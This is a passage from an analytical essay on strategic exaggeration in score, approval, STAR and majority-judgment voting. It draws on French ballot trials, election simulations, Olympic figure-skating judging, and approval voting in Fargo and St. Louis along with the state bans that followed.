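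Voters divided the candidates in much the same way on every scale. They approved 23% of candidates on average, and put 22% in the upper half of the scale from 0 to 3 and 23% in the upper half of the scale from 0 to 5. Total scores also changed little. With more steps, voters gave some approved candidates less than the full score and some unapproved candidates more than 0, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

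The two effects did not balance perfectly. As a share of the maximum, Mélenchon's average score fell from 0.54 under approval voting to 0.49 on the six-step scale, while Asselineau's rose from 0.05 to 0.09. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon warn that with other candidates the effects might fail to cancel, and a longer scale could then change the candidates' ranking.

### Unequal weight on longer scales

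Baujard and colleagues measured voters' weight by checking whether each ballot used both ends of the scale, since only those ballots put the largest possible gap between two candidates. Nearly everyone gave 0 to several candidates, so in practice the result depended on whether a voter gave anyone the top score.

On the scale from 0 to 3, 16.5% of voters gave no candidate the highest score, compared with 35% on the scale from 0 to 5. Ballots were assigned at random and the difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the longer scale must have caused it. Baujard and her co-authors think these voters were trying to express a judgment and did not believe that any candidate deserved the highest score. By not using that score, they gave up part of their influence over the result.

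Fairness is an argument for short scales when only some voters are strategic. Strategic voters have full weight on any scale, but the share of voters with less than full weight more than doubles when the scale grows from four steps to six. Suppose two neighbours both like Macron and reject Fillon. If one scores them 4 and 0 and the other 5 and 0, the second has a quarter more influence on the contest between the two candidates, though both neighbours would cast the same vote on an approval ballot. If all voters are strategic, the length of the scale makes no difference.

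Many voters who gave a candidate full support on the approval ballot gave the same candidate only a middle score on a numerical scale, which reduced the weight of their support. Among voters who approved Macron, 44% gave him a middle score on the scale from 0 to 3 and 73% on the scale from 0 to 5. For Mélenchon, the shares were 36% and 66%.

The measure counts how many voters fall short of full weight, but not how far they fall short. A voter who stops one step below the top loses a third of their weight on the scale from 0 to 3, but only a fifth on the scale from 0 to 5. If everyone who fell short did so by one step, the average loss across all voters would be 5.5% on the shorter scale and 7% on the longer one. More voters lose influence on the longer scale, but the total loss may not be much greater.

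The measure can also overstate a voter's influence. Someone who gives 5 to a hopeless candidate, and 3 and 2 to the two front-runners, has used the whole scale but has only a fifth of the possible influence on which front-runner wins.

An approval voter who approves nobody uses only one end of the scale, contrary to Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon's claim that every approval voter uses all of it. Even a voter who approves some candidates and not others may have no influence on the contest between the front-runners. A voter who scores the front-runners 4 and 2 out of 5 has two-fifths of the full weight in that contest. On an approval ballot, the same voter has full weight if they approve only one of the two, and none if they approve both or neither. Fairness between honest and strategic voters is therefore a better argument against a 21-step scale than for a two-step one.

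Defenders of long scales can reply that voters are entitled to use less than their full weight. Sylvain Spinelli, who leads a French association that campaigns for score voting, told Laslier in an interview that voters who avoid the ends of the scale are "abstaining just a bit" and leaving more of the decision to others. This is a good reply if those voters understand that they are giving up influence. But Spinelli also conceded that voters might confuse the method with school marking, where a teacher loses no influence by never giving full marks.

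### Voting without consequences

The French test ballots had no effect on the official result, and participants knew this. A letter inviting voters in Crolles, another town in the 2017 trial, said so. Baujard and her co-authors expect that if a country adopted score voting, parties and the media would discuss how to use it and more people would vote strategically.

In *Incentivized choice in large-scale voting experiments*, Artiga Gonzalez, Granic and colleagues (2024) studied approval and plurality voting in a representative sample of 1,240 people in the Netherlands and found that giving participants an incentive did not change how they voted. This is some evidence that the lack of consequences in voting experiments matters less than one might think. But an approval ballot has no middle scores, so the result is little evidence of whether voters would keep using them on a longer scale when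 the outcome was at stake.

Voters in the trials, unlike the laboratory participants, also had no information about how others were voting under the same method. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested the effect of this information under Borda's method. Surprisingly few participants manipulated their rankings, even when they knew the other voters' preferences. Significantly more did so once the experimenters also told them how the others had voted.

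In Iowa and Paris, participants saw the results of each election and then voted again. The French voters scored the candidates only once, and the published polls reported support under the official method, not who was ahead on points. The trials therefore probably underestimate how much people would exaggerate in a binding election, especially after the first one. A long scale is least fair when some voters are honest and others are strategic, as would be the case until everyone had learned the tactic.

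## Simulations of how often exaggeration works and what it costs, 2000 to 2026

A programmer who simulates an election sets the voters' true opinions, which researchers at a polling station have to guess. The programmer can then run the election with sincere ballots and again with exaggerated ones, and compare the winners. Some researchers measure how much worse the winner is for voters when they exaggerate. Others count how often a group could change the winner by exaggerating. Score voting does much better on the first measure than on the second.

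### Measuring what voters lose

In *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, Shentrup imagines three brothers who can buy one piece of fruit between them, and uses numbers to represent how much happiness each would get from it.

| | Apple | Orange | Banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Brother 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Brother 3 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| *Total* | *9* | *27* | *18* |

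The orange has the highest total. If the brothers buy the banana, which two of them prefer, they lose nine units compared with the best choice. Warren Smith, the advocate of score voting, averages this loss over many simulated elections and calls it Bayesian regret. *Bayesian Regret for Dummies* describes it as "expected avoidable human unhappiness".

Regret depends on the number of voters and the unit of utility, so percentages are easier to compare. The statistician Jameson Quinn uses voter satisfaction efficiency, which the Center for Election Science defines as:

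voter satisfaction efficiency = 1 − (regret of the method ÷ regret of a random winner)

Picking a fruit at random gives an average total of 18 and therefore an average regret of 9. The orange scores 100%, the banana 0% and the apple −100%. Weber's percentages for approval and plurality voting use the same scale.

Both measures add up the utilities of different people, so anyone who agrees with Balinski and Laraki that grades should not be added has reason to distrust them. The measures' design also favors score voting, because score voting elects the candidate with the highest total utility whenever voters write down their exact utilities.

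How much harm exaggeration does can depend entirely on what voters know. Suppose three brothers are choosing a fruit, and each gives the top score to every fruit he likes better than average and the bottom score to the rest. All three support the orange and two support the banana, so the orange wins and exaggerating does no harm. If they all know that the choice is between the orange and the banana, each supports only the one he prefers, and the banana wins by two to one.

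### Smith's simulations

In *Range voting*, Smith (2000) tested 30 combinations of a voting rule and a way of filling in the ballot. The program gave each voter a utility for each candidate, either at random or based on their positions on one to four issues. The simulations covered 144 settings, with 5 to 200 voters and two to five candidates, and ran at least 666,666 elections for each figure.

Honest score voters stretched their utilities to fill the scale, while strategic ones gave only the highest and lowest scores. Score voting had the lowest regret in every setting, both when all voters were honest and when all were strategic. The table shows two sets of results, both with five candidates, that Shentrup converted into satisfaction percentages. In instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates, and officials repeatedly eliminate the one with the fewest first choices and transfer each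 of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on it.

| Method and voters | Random opinions, 20 voters | Two issues, 50 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting, honest | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Approval voting, honest | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| A Condorcet method, honest | 85.2% | 85.4% |
| Score or approval voting, strategic | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Instant-runoff voting, honest | 78.5% | 76.3% |
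| Plurality voting, honest | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| A Condorcet method, strategic | 42.6% | 41.3% |
| Instant-runoff or plurality voting, strategic | 39.1% | 39.2% |

In simulations with random opinions, score voting's regret becomes more than six times as large when every voter exaggerates. Voters are still slightly more satisfied than under honest instant-runoff voting, and much more satisfied than under honest plurality voting.

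The size of the loss from exaggeration depends partly on what counts as honest. Score voting falls short of 100% even with honest voters because they stretch their utilities to fill the scale, which hides how much one voter cares compared with another. With two candidates, every stretched ballot gives one the maximum and the other the minimum, so score voting becomes a majority vote and reaches only 80.5%. With three candidates and random opinions, Smith's figures work out at 91.5% for stretched scores and 87.2% for voters who give the top score to every candidate they find better than average. This exaggeration therefore lowers the result by 4.3 points compared with stretched ballots, and by 12.8 points compared with ballots that report exact utilities.

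### What the simulated voters know

The strategic voters in these simulations respond to polls, but the program always makes candidates 1 and 2 the front-runners, whatever the voters think of them. Smith argues that this loses no generality, since the program generates every candidate's utilities in the same way. In real elections, however, candidates usually lead the polls because many voters like them.

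Under plurality voting, Smith's strategic voters choose between two candidates picked at random. The results confirm this, since with five candidates and random opinions, strategic plurality voting has a regret of 0.915, the same as a majority vote between a random pair. The low figures at the bottom of the table are therefore largely due to the arbitrary polls, and the simulations probably overstate score voting's lead over its strategic rivals.

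The uninformative polls also make score voting look worse. Voters who ignore them and give the top score to every candidate they find better than average reach 86.3%, the table's figure for honest approval voting. So of the nearly 18 points that strategic score voting loses, about ten come from using only the ends of the scale and seven from following the polls.

Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, used more realistic polls. The simulated polls record which candidates voters approve of, with random errors added that have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Under every method where voters gained by taking the polls into account, their doing so also produced better winners on average. In plurality voting, for instance, an informative poll helps a majority unite behind one candidate instead of splitting its votes. The overall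 result contradicts William Poundstone's book, quoted in *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically*, which concluded from Smith's simulations that every system did better with honest voters.

According to Equal Vote, a group that campaigns for voting reform, Quinn's simulations found that score voting works best with honest voters, while plurality and approval voting work better with strategic ones. This makes sense because exaggerating removes information from a score ballot, whereas an approval ballot has no such information to lose when a voter moves the line between approved and unapproved candidates. In *A Satisficing Voter Model*, another simulation with strategies based on Quinn's, strategic score voting appears to become nearly optimal, though according to the page the strategies may contain mistakes.

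Poor knowledge of the candidates can matter much more than exaggeration. Smith reran the elections with voters who misjudged their own utilities by random amounts. The utilities ran from 0 to 1, and in the most extreme version the errors had a standard deviation of 0.99. With 200 voters, four candidates and random opinions, these errors alone lowered satisfaction from 95% to 26%, while exaggeration alone lowered it from 95% to 80%. Both together lowered it to 22%.

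### When only one side exaggerates

Comparing an electorate where everyone is honest with one where everyone is strategic can miss the worst case. In the hundred-voter election from the first section, A wins whether everyone is sincere or everyone exaggerates, so regret is 0 both times. When only B's forty supporters exaggerate, B wins. Regret is 160, the gap between the two candidates' sincere totals, which gives a satisfaction of 38%.

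Quinn's simulations include one-sided elections, in which the leading candidate's supporters vote honestly and the runner-up's supporters vote strategically. The Center for Election Science considers this unlikely, since the leader's supporters would probably retaliate if they saw the other side organising. It still recommends studying the case, because the runner-up's supporters are more likely to exaggerate if they think it could succeed.

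Critics of score voting worried that if, for example, more of George W. Bush's supporters than Al Gore's voted strategically, Bush would have a huge advantage. *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)* replies that score voting still had less regret than instant-runoff and Condorcet methods in simulations designed to make this problem severe. It gives no figures, so the size of the difference in regret is unclear.

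Average regret is also a poor test of the critics' complaint because it does not show who loses. If one party's supporters exaggerate more in every election, the same people lose each time, yet average regret could rise only slightly despite this persistent bias against honest voters.

### The case that exaggeration does little harm

Supporters of score voting argue that it is no worse than approval voting even if everyone exaggerates. Núñez and Laslier's theorem supports this for large elections. Smith adds that some voters, perhaps a tenth, will be honest, and that their middle scores can improve the result.

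In an example adapted from the mathematician Donald Saari, 999 of a thousand voters value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the last prefers C to B and B to A. If everyone approves their top two, B wins by 1,000 to 999, although nearly everyone prefers A. Under score voting, if just eleven of the 999 give B their honest 0.9, A wins by 999 to 998.9. Honest voters help A win here because they belong to the overwhelming majority. But in the election of a hundred voters, the sixty voters' honest 5s for B helped to defeat their favourite.

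Supporters also say that a voter loses little by being sincere. Shentrup (2017) quotes an estimate that a sincere ballot, stretched to fill the scale, has at least about 91% of the effect of a perfectly strategic one with three candidates, and at least 80% with five. The sincere ballot also does better on average than one that gives points only to the voter's favourite. Shentrup argues that because the best ballot is difficult to work out, a typical voter who tries may do worse than a sincere one.

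Myerson and Weber's model gives a similar result when a voter thinks all three possible ties are equally likely. If the voter values the candidates at 1, *x* and 0 and gives them those scores, the expected gain is proportional to 1 + *x*² + (1 − *x*)². On the same scale, the best ballot gives 1 + *x* or 2 − *x*, whichever is larger. The sincere ballot always achieves at least 92.8% of the best ballot's expected gain.

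But this depends on voters not knowing who the front-runners are. In the same model, exaggerating helps a voter far more when only two candidates can win. Polls usually identify the front-runners in a national election, so the claim that voters lose little by being sincere is weakest in the elections where people care most about strategy.

Another defence is that a majority can always get its way if its members give the top score to their favourite and the bottom score to everyone else, as the Center for Election Science's *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule* points out. The sixty could have elected A this way. But this defence relies on honest voters learning to exaggerate and realising in time that they need to. *range voting harmful* (2024) argues instead that if strategic voters use only the ends of the scale anyway, approval voting puts everyone else on a more equal footing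 with them.

### STAR voting

STAR voting (Score Then Automatic Runoff), invented in 2014, is meant to keep the benefits of scores while removing much of the reason to exaggerate. Voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, and the two candidates with the highest totals go into a runoff. Each ballot then counts as one vote for the finalist the voter scored higher.

In the example election with a hundred voters, a runoff would stop B's forty supporters from succeeding by exaggerating. If only they exaggerate, B gets 700 points, A 540 and C 120 on the scale from 0 to 10. A and B reach the runoff, where the size of the gap between the two finalists no longer matters, and A wins because sixty ballots put A higher.

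The forty could still try to keep A out of the runoff by supporting C, whom they dislike. If they score C at 9, C gets 480 points, which is not enough to overtake A. If the sixty had liked C slightly more and given C a 4, C would have reached the runoff in A's place with 600 points and lost to B.

STAR adds a risk to exaggerating, because a voter who gives both finalists 5, or both 0, has no say in the runoff. Equal Vote argues that this discourages voters from giving 0 to all of their favourite's rivals or 5 to every acceptable candidate. But voters can still exaggerate while keeping their order of preference, for example by changing scores of 5, 3, 2 and 0 to 5, 4, 1 and 0.

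The runoff also discards some of the information score voting was meant to use. In the brothers example, the orange and the banana reach the runoff, and the banana wins two to one even if all three brothers are honest. Likewise, in the Electowiki election where 51 voters slightly prefer A and 49 strongly prefer B, STAR elects A. It protects a majority from exaggeration by a minority, but it also prevents a minority with much more at stake from winning honestly.

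Despite this, STAR and a Condorcet method achieved the highest voter satisfaction of the methods Wolk and colleagues tested in simulations. They generated 10,000 electorates, each with 5,001 voters and six candidates. To avoid unrealistically uniform opinion, they grouped voters into clusters with similar views on related issues.

They also measured how much voters gained from particular strategies. For each strategy, they took a group that might use it and changed its members' ballots one at a time, starting with the voter who had the most to gain, until the winner changed. They then divided the last voter's gain by the gap between that voter's favourite and an average candidate. If the winner never changed, the election counted as zero. The average gain from the most rewarding strategy was 14% under plurality voting, 10% under approval voting, 3% under instant-runoff voting and 2% under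 STAR.

The 2% figure for STAR leaves out some of the reward for exaggerating. Wolk and colleagues compare each strategy with the more rewarding of two ordinary ways of voting, and under STAR one of these already uses more 5s and 0s than an honest ballot. They describe no strategies for plain score voting, so the study does not isolate the effect of the runoff. Equal Vote reports that in Quinn's earlier results, strategy under STAR was about as likely to backfire as to help, and plain score voting ranked above only plurality voting.

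Wolk directs the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR. But Quinn's simulations came before the campaign, and Quinn had hoped they would favour median methods such as majority judgment. Early versions of the simulations also guided the choice of scale. Six steps gave noticeably better winners than fewer steps, and adding more brought diminishing returns.

### How often a group can change the winner

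In *Strategic voting and nomination*, Green-Armytage (2011) examined how often some group of voters could replace the sincere winner with a candidate they all prefer. For score voting, the program tests each losing candidate in turn. Every voter who prefers that candidate to the winner gives the candidate the top score and all others the bottom score, while all other voters stay sincere. If the candidate then wins, the election counts as vulnerable.

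Some of the opinions came from the American National Election Studies, which ask respondents to rate politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage used the surveys from presidential election years between 1968 and 2008 and simulated an election for every possible set of three to six of the politicians rated that year. The other electorates were artificial and of two kinds. In one, voters and candidates had positions on several issues, and voters preferred the nearest candidate. In the other, each voter's utility for each candidate was an independent random number.

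The table shows the share of elections that a group could change. The artificial electorates have 99 voters, and the issue-based ones have four issues. Minimax is a Condorcet method that elects the candidate whose heaviest opposition in any head-to-head contest is smallest.

| Method | Survey, 3 candidates | Survey, 6 candidates | Issues, 3 candidates | Random, 3 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
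| Score voting | 58.7% | 92.8% | 46.9% | 99.0% |
| Approval voting | 57.8% | 88.2% | 47.2% | 98.6% |
| Borda's method | 55.3% | 92.1% | 44.9% | 99.0% |
| Plurality voting | 28.9% | 69.6% | 21.2% | 95.1% |
| Minimax | 28.0% | 56.8% | 19.8% | 95.1% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 3.1% | 22.1% | 3.1% | 16.0% |

Score and approval voting are among the most vulnerable methods in every column, and instant-runoff voting is the least vulnerable. Green-Armytage cites Nicolaus Tideman's study of 87 elections, which found a similar order, with score voting second to last and approval voting last.

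The small difference between score and approval voting matters for proposals to shorten the scale. In the survey data, cutting the scale to two grades, as in approval voting, reduces the share of vulnerable elections by less than one percentage point with three candidates and by less than five with six. These figures assume that sincere approval voters approve every candidate they find better than average, though Green-Armytage acknowledges that other assumptions are possible.

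Instant-runoff voting resists manipulation because voters cannot help a candidate by ranking a rival lower. Officials count a lower choice only after eliminating every candidate ranked above it. In the hundred-voter election, A has sixty first choices, so the other forty voters cannot stop A from winning. Voters can still gain by abandoning a favourite who would lose the final round, but such opportunities are rarer.

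Strategies are also harder to use under instant-runoff voting than under score voting. Green-Armytage tested a simple strategy in which everyone who prefers the challenger moves the challenger to the top and the sincere winner to the bottom. Under score voting, this worked in nearly every election that any strategy could change, compared with about two-thirds of such elections under instant-runoff voting, where the rest required more careful coordination.

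### Comparing frequency with cost

Smith compares strategic voters under one method with strategic voters under another, which these results make harder to defend. If instant-runoff voting seldom rewards strategy, more of its voters may remain honest. In Smith's simulations, honest instant-runoff voting and strategic score voting satisfy voters almost equally, at 78.5% and 79.0%. Quinn argued in *Simplified VSE graph* (Quinn and Smith, 2017) that an entirely strategic instant-runoff electorate was unlikely, because the strategy in Quinn's program was designed for a lone strategist and ordinary people would never think of it.

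Whether score voting does better than Condorcet methods depends on this assumption. Smith concedes that an honest Condorcet method has up to 30% less regret than strategic score voting, but considers this relevant only if voters wrongly believe that honesty is their best strategy. Voters would not need to believe that honesty is always best, however. In 72% of the three-candidate elections in the survey data, no group could change the minimax winner.

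A count of successful manipulations does not measure the harm they do, either. In an example from Green-Armytage, loosely based on the 2000 American election, Bush wins a plurality vote with 49%. If the 3% who prefer Ralph Nader vote for Gore instead, Gore wins with 51%. This counts as manipulation, although a majority prefers the new winner. Under score voting, by contrast, a successful manipulation always replaces the sincere winner with a candidate who had a lower sincere total.

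Like the Orsay test, the count leaves out retaliation by the winner's supporters. A high figure therefore means that voters often have a reason to start exaggerating, but not that the wrong candidate will usually win once both sides exaggerate.

The share of vulnerable elections depends heavily on how the program generates opinions. When utilities are random and independent, all the candidates are about equally popular, and the winner's average lead shrinks as the electorate grows, so a determined group can nearly always overcome it. With three candidates, the share of vulnerable elections under score voting rises from 61% with nine voters to 100% with 999. In the issue-based model, it rises only from 42% with nine voters to 47% with 2,559, because candidates near the centre of opinion keep their advantage in a large electorate.

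Satisfaction results depend on the model too. In a later message about further research, Smith reported one model in which score voting is the best method for honest voters and another in which Condorcet methods are better. Smith warned that these results depended on exactly how the model was defined.

How voters scale their sincere scores affects how many must exaggerate to change the result. In the hundred-voter election, B wins if twenty-one of B's supporters exaggerate and everyone else keeps their original scores. If all voters first stretch their scores to fill the scale, A leads by 880 to 640 and each exaggerator reduces that lead by only seven points, so thirty-five of B's forty supporters must exaggerate. Simulations that assume stretched ballots therefore make score voting look safer than it would be with voters like those in the French trials, many of whom gave no candidate the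 top score.

None of the eight methods Green-Armytage studied uses medians, so the results do not show how often a group could change the winner under majority judgment. The resampled Orsay ballots suggest that this would happen less often than with summed points, but they come from only one town. In Darlington's constructed elections between similar candidates, however, the median gave little extra protection.

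## Scores and grades in decisions that count, 2002 to 2026

Figure-skating judges decide who wins medals, and their national federations care about the result. Voters in Fargo and St. Louis have filled public offices by approval voting, and a French campaign has used majority judgment to choose a presidential candidate. By contrast, simulated voters exaggerate because a program makes them, and the French trial ballots could not affect who became president.

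### Figure skating before and after 2002

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, nine judges marked the pairs event on a scale up to 6.0. Officials used the marks only to work out each judge's ranking of the pairs. In the deciding free skate, five judges ranked the Russians Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze first, and four ranked the Canadians Jamie Salé and David Pelletier first.

The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then said that her country's skating federation had pressured her to favour the Russian pair, a claim she later withdrew. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a duplicate gold medal. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* recounts that the International Skating Union voted to change the judging system four months after the event.

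The scandal therefore arose under a system that counted only how each judge ranked the pairs. A judge who wanted to help one pair gained nothing from an extreme mark, because a lead of a tenth of a point counted as much as a lead of two points. With the other eight judges split four to four, the ninth could decide the result by swapping two pairs in the ranking.

Under the new system, judges score each jump, spin and other element, as well as several qualities of the whole performance. Officials drop the highest and lowest marks for each item, average the rest, and add the results to get the skater's total. The union also hid which judge had given which mark. This was supposed to protect judges from outside pressure, since a federation could no longer check whether a judge had kept a promise.

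The economist Eric Zitzewitz measured how far judges favour skaters from their own country. In Good Authority's *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, he reports that this bias grew by about 20% after the union introduced anonymity, which also stopped journalists and the public from monitoring the judges. The same reform introduced dropped marks and summed points, so the increase cannot be attributed to any one of the three changes, but dropping the extremes did not eliminate the bias. The union ended anonymity in 2016.

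### One judge and a bloc

Suppose nine judges honestly mark a performance out of 10. Five give it 7.0, and the other four give it 6.8, 6.9, 7.1 and 7.2. Some of those who gave 7.0 then raise their marks to 10. The table shows the result under three ways of counting, including the trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the extremes, in this case one mark at each end.

| Judges who exaggerate | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
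|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 7.33 | 7.03 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 7.67 | 7.46 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 7.89 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 8.31 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 8.67 | 8.74 | 10.0 |

If one judge exaggerates by giving a 10, officials drop that mark and count the 7.2 they would otherwise have dropped. This raises the total of the seven remaining marks by only 0.2. The judge could have had the same effect by giving 7.2, so a higher mark gains nothing more.

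A second exaggerator changes this, because officials can drop only one of the two 10s. With four exaggerators, the trimmed mean gives almost no more protection than the ordinary mean. With five, it is slightly worse than the ordinary mean, because four of the seven marks that count are 10s. The median barely moves until the bloc has a majority, and then it rises to 10. In 2002, a majority of five of the nine judges placed the Russian pair first.

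The trimmed mean protects better against a single judge when the honest marks are close together. If the highest honest mark had been 9 instead of 7.2, one exaggerator could have raised the trimmed mean by 0.29. A judge can also add a little to every item and stay within the range of the other marks, so that no mark looks odd. In the example, raising ten items from 7.0 to 7.2 would lift the skater's total by 0.29.

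Trimming is also popular outside sport. The International Organization of Securities Commissions recommends it for financial benchmarks because it weakens an individual's incentive to manipulate them. However, Zitzewitz warned in an email to The Christian Science Monitor that excluding extremes "looks good" but may have a real drawback. Zitzewitz estimates that both ski jumping and figure skating discard too much, skating especially, and this may encourage skating judges to trade votes. Judging from the table, the reason could be that a biased judge who acts alone achieves almost nothing and so has reason to find an ally.

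Ski-jumping judges also favour their compatriots, but the other judges on the panel tend to offset the bias, whereas in skating they tend to reinforce it. Zitzewitz connects this difference with how judges are selected. A central body chooses the Olympic ski-jumping judges and is less likely to select biased ones, while the national federations that choose skating judges are more likely to select them. Voters are not selected in this way, and a secret ballot leaves them with no reputation to protect, so elections cannot limit bias as ski jumping does.

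### Approval voting in two American cities

Fargo, the largest city in North Dakota, adopted approval voting in 2018, when more than 63% of voters supported it in a ballot initiative. Two city commissioners had won seats in 2016 with 15% and 16% of the vote, according to MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026). The city used approval voting in 2020, 2022 and 2024, with no run-off.

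St. Louis, Missouri, uses approval voting only in its nonpartisan March primary, under Proposition D, which voters passed in 2020. The top two candidates then meet in an April general election, according to KBIA's *St. Louis Votes To Remake Local Elections, Residency Requirement Remains* (2020).

Voters in both cities have made little use of the option to approve more than one candidate. Ballots in 38 races had an average of 1.3 approvals each, according to approval.vote, a website that analyses such elections. The table uses its reports *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022), *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021), *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025), *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025) and *St. Louis, MO Alderman* (2025).

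| Race | Candidates | Ballots | Approvals per ballot | Approved exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | 15,090 | 1.59 | at least 41% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2021 | 4 | 44,571 | 1.56 | at least 43% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2025 | 4 | 34,945 | 1.40 | 67% |
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 | 3 | 33,667 | 1.23 | at least 77% |
| St. Louis Ward 11, 2025 | 3 | 1,152 | 1.13 | at least 86% |

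The minimums follow from the averages. The Fargo ballots had 8,833 approvals beyond one each. Even if each came from a different voter, the other 6,257 voters, or 41%, approved only one candidate. This assumes the count excludes blank ballots.

Blank ballots matter because Fargo votes for its mayor and commissioners on the same day as the state primary, and campaigners have published conflicting averages of approvals per ballot for the same elections. For the two-seat commission race of 2020, the Center for Election Science's *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election* gives an average of 1.8, with the two winners on 44% and 42% of ballots. The same group told the Colorado Secretary of State that the average was 2.3 and that both winners had over 50%. The official results give the leading candidate 24% of all votes cast, but MPR News (2022) reports that 55% of voters chose that candidate.

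These figures can all be right. Multiplying 24% by 1.8 gives about 43%, and multiplying it by 2.3 gives 55%, so the group seems to have divided the same votes by two different numbers of ballots. The lower average, 1.8, probably includes people who skipped the city race. Including such people may also explain why the Center for Election Science's *Fargo's Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly* gives 1.37 for the 2022 mayoral race instead of 1.59. In the 2018 commission election, when voters could choose at most two candidates, the averages corresponding to 1.8 and 2.3 were 1.6 and 1.8, so removing the limit raised the average only modestly.

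### Were the single approvals strategic?

A voter who approves only one candidate may be trying to avoid helping a rival, or may like only one, know only one, or mark one name out of habit. The average number of approvals is not enough to tell these explanations apart. If opinions were random, strategic voters who approved everyone they found better than average would approve half the field, or an average of 1.5 candidates in a race with three serious contenders. St. Louis voters came close to this in 2021, with an average of 1.56 approvals, but honest voters could produce the same result.

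The 2025 mayoral primary can be examined more closely because Electorama's *St. Louis 2025 Mayoral Election* lists how many voters cast each possible combination of approvals. Cara Spencer had 23,826 approvals, the incumbent mayor Tishaura Jones 11,612, Michael Butler 8,701 and Andrew Jones 4,769. The table shows how many of each candidate's supporters approved nobody else. Its last column gives the expected share if voters had approved each candidate independently, at that candidate's overall rate.

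| Candidate | Approved nobody else | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Cara Spencer | 61% | 43% |
| Tishaura Jones | 58% | 21% |
| Michael Butler | 16% | 18% |
| Andrew Jones | 17% | 16% |

The figures for supporters of the two trailing candidates are close to what independence alone would produce, so they can be explained without assuming that these voters strategically added a front-runner to a favourite who was likely to lose. Spencer's and Tishaura Jones's supporters do differ from independence, but their high figures don't require strategy either, because people who like a mayor often dislike the main challenger. Independence is also only a rough standard, since it would leave about 14% of ballots blank, and only 37 ballots were.

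The rules of the primary provide a better test. Spencer had more than twice as many approvals as anyone else, so the 14,588 people who approved only Spencer had no effect on who advanced. The close contest was for second place, where Mayor Tishaura Jones led Butler by 2,911 approvals. If a fifth of those 14,588 voters had also approved Butler, Butler would have faced Spencer in April and Jones would have been eliminated. A strategic Spencer supporter who expected Spencer to finish first easily would have used the ballot to help choose the opponent.

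Tishaura Jones's supporters had a good strategic reason not to approve Butler, because doing so could eliminate their favourite, while Spencer's supporters had hardly any such reason. Yet 80% of Jones's supporters and 78% of Spencer's did not approve Butler. Different opinions of Butler may have hidden some strategic voting. But if fear of helping a rival had been the main reason for approving only one candidate, the gap between the two groups should have been much wider.

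Voters approved even fewer candidates in the three-candidate races lower down the ballot. This fits the idea that many people approve only the names they know, although a shorter list also gives them fewer candidates to approve.

Although voters in the mayoral primary approved few candidates, 83.5% expressed a preference between the two main contenders, Spencer and Tishaura Jones, by approving only one of them. Another 8.9% approved both, and 7.5% approved neither. Of those who approved only one of the two, 71% chose Spencer, who won the April election by 64.1% to 35.8%, according to Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri, 2025 (March 4 top two primary)*. About 15,000 more people voted in April, so the difference between 71% and 64% does not necessarily mean that anyone exaggerated in March.

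### The bans in North Dakota and Missouri

Fargo can no longer use approval voting. In 2023, the North Dakota legislature passed a ban sponsored by Ben Koppelman, a Republican state representative, but Governor Doug Burgum vetoed the bill as "an egregious example of state overreach". Koppelman tried again with *House Bill No. 1297* (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2025), which passed the House 75 to 16 and the Senate 38 to 8. Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it on 16 April 2025, according to a statement on the ban by the campaign group Reform Fargo.

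The law prohibits approval voting and ranked-choice voting in elections for any local, state or federal office, and it voids conflicting city and county ordinances. It does not mention ballots with longer scales or named grades.

Koppelman told MPR News that approval voting elects candidates who "pander to the middle", and that people across the state should have the same right to pick one candidate. His case had little to do with exaggeration. His first complaint is similar to the dispute between Laslier and Laraki over whether a voting method should favour centrists.

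Josh Boschee won Fargo's June 2026 mayoral election, held under the old rules, with 46.7% of 21,627 votes, ahead of Michelle Turnberg with 27.7% and three others, according to *North Dakota Election Results*. The political scientist Andrew Eggers had warned before the vote that such a crowded race could elect someone with little support, but Boschee had more votes than any two rivals combined, so no rival lost merely because one other candidate had split the vote. In the race for two commission seats, the leading candidate had 17.6% of the votes, not far above the shares that had prompted the reform. Each voter had two votes, so up to 35% of voters may have supported that candidate.

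Missouri voters passed a constitutional amendment in November 2024 that bans approval and ranked-choice voting. KCUR's *Missouri passes Amendment 7 to ban ranked choice and non-citizen voting* (2024) reports that Missouri was the eleventh state to adopt such a ban. The amendment, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Article VIII, Missouri Constitution*, exempts nonpartisan municipal elections in any city that already had an ordinance allowing more than one vote. St. Louis can therefore keep approval voting, but no other Missouri city can adopt it.

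### Majority judgment in the Popular Primary

In January 2022, a citizens' campaign called the Popular Primary used majority judgment to choose a single candidate for the French left in that year's presidential election. About 392,000 people voted online, roughly 84% of those registered. They graded seven candidates as Very Good, Good, Fairly Good, Passable or Inadequate (*très bien*, *bien*, *assez bien*, *passable* and *insuffisant*).

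The question differed from the one at Orsay. Voters had to say how good each person would be "to win for ecology and social justice" in the presidential election, as translated by Daily Kos, an American political blog. Balinski and Laraki wanted grades to express only merit, but here a voter who admired a candidate but expected a heavy defeat could honestly give a low grade. This makes exaggeration harder to identify, because an honest grade already depends on the polls and the other candidates.

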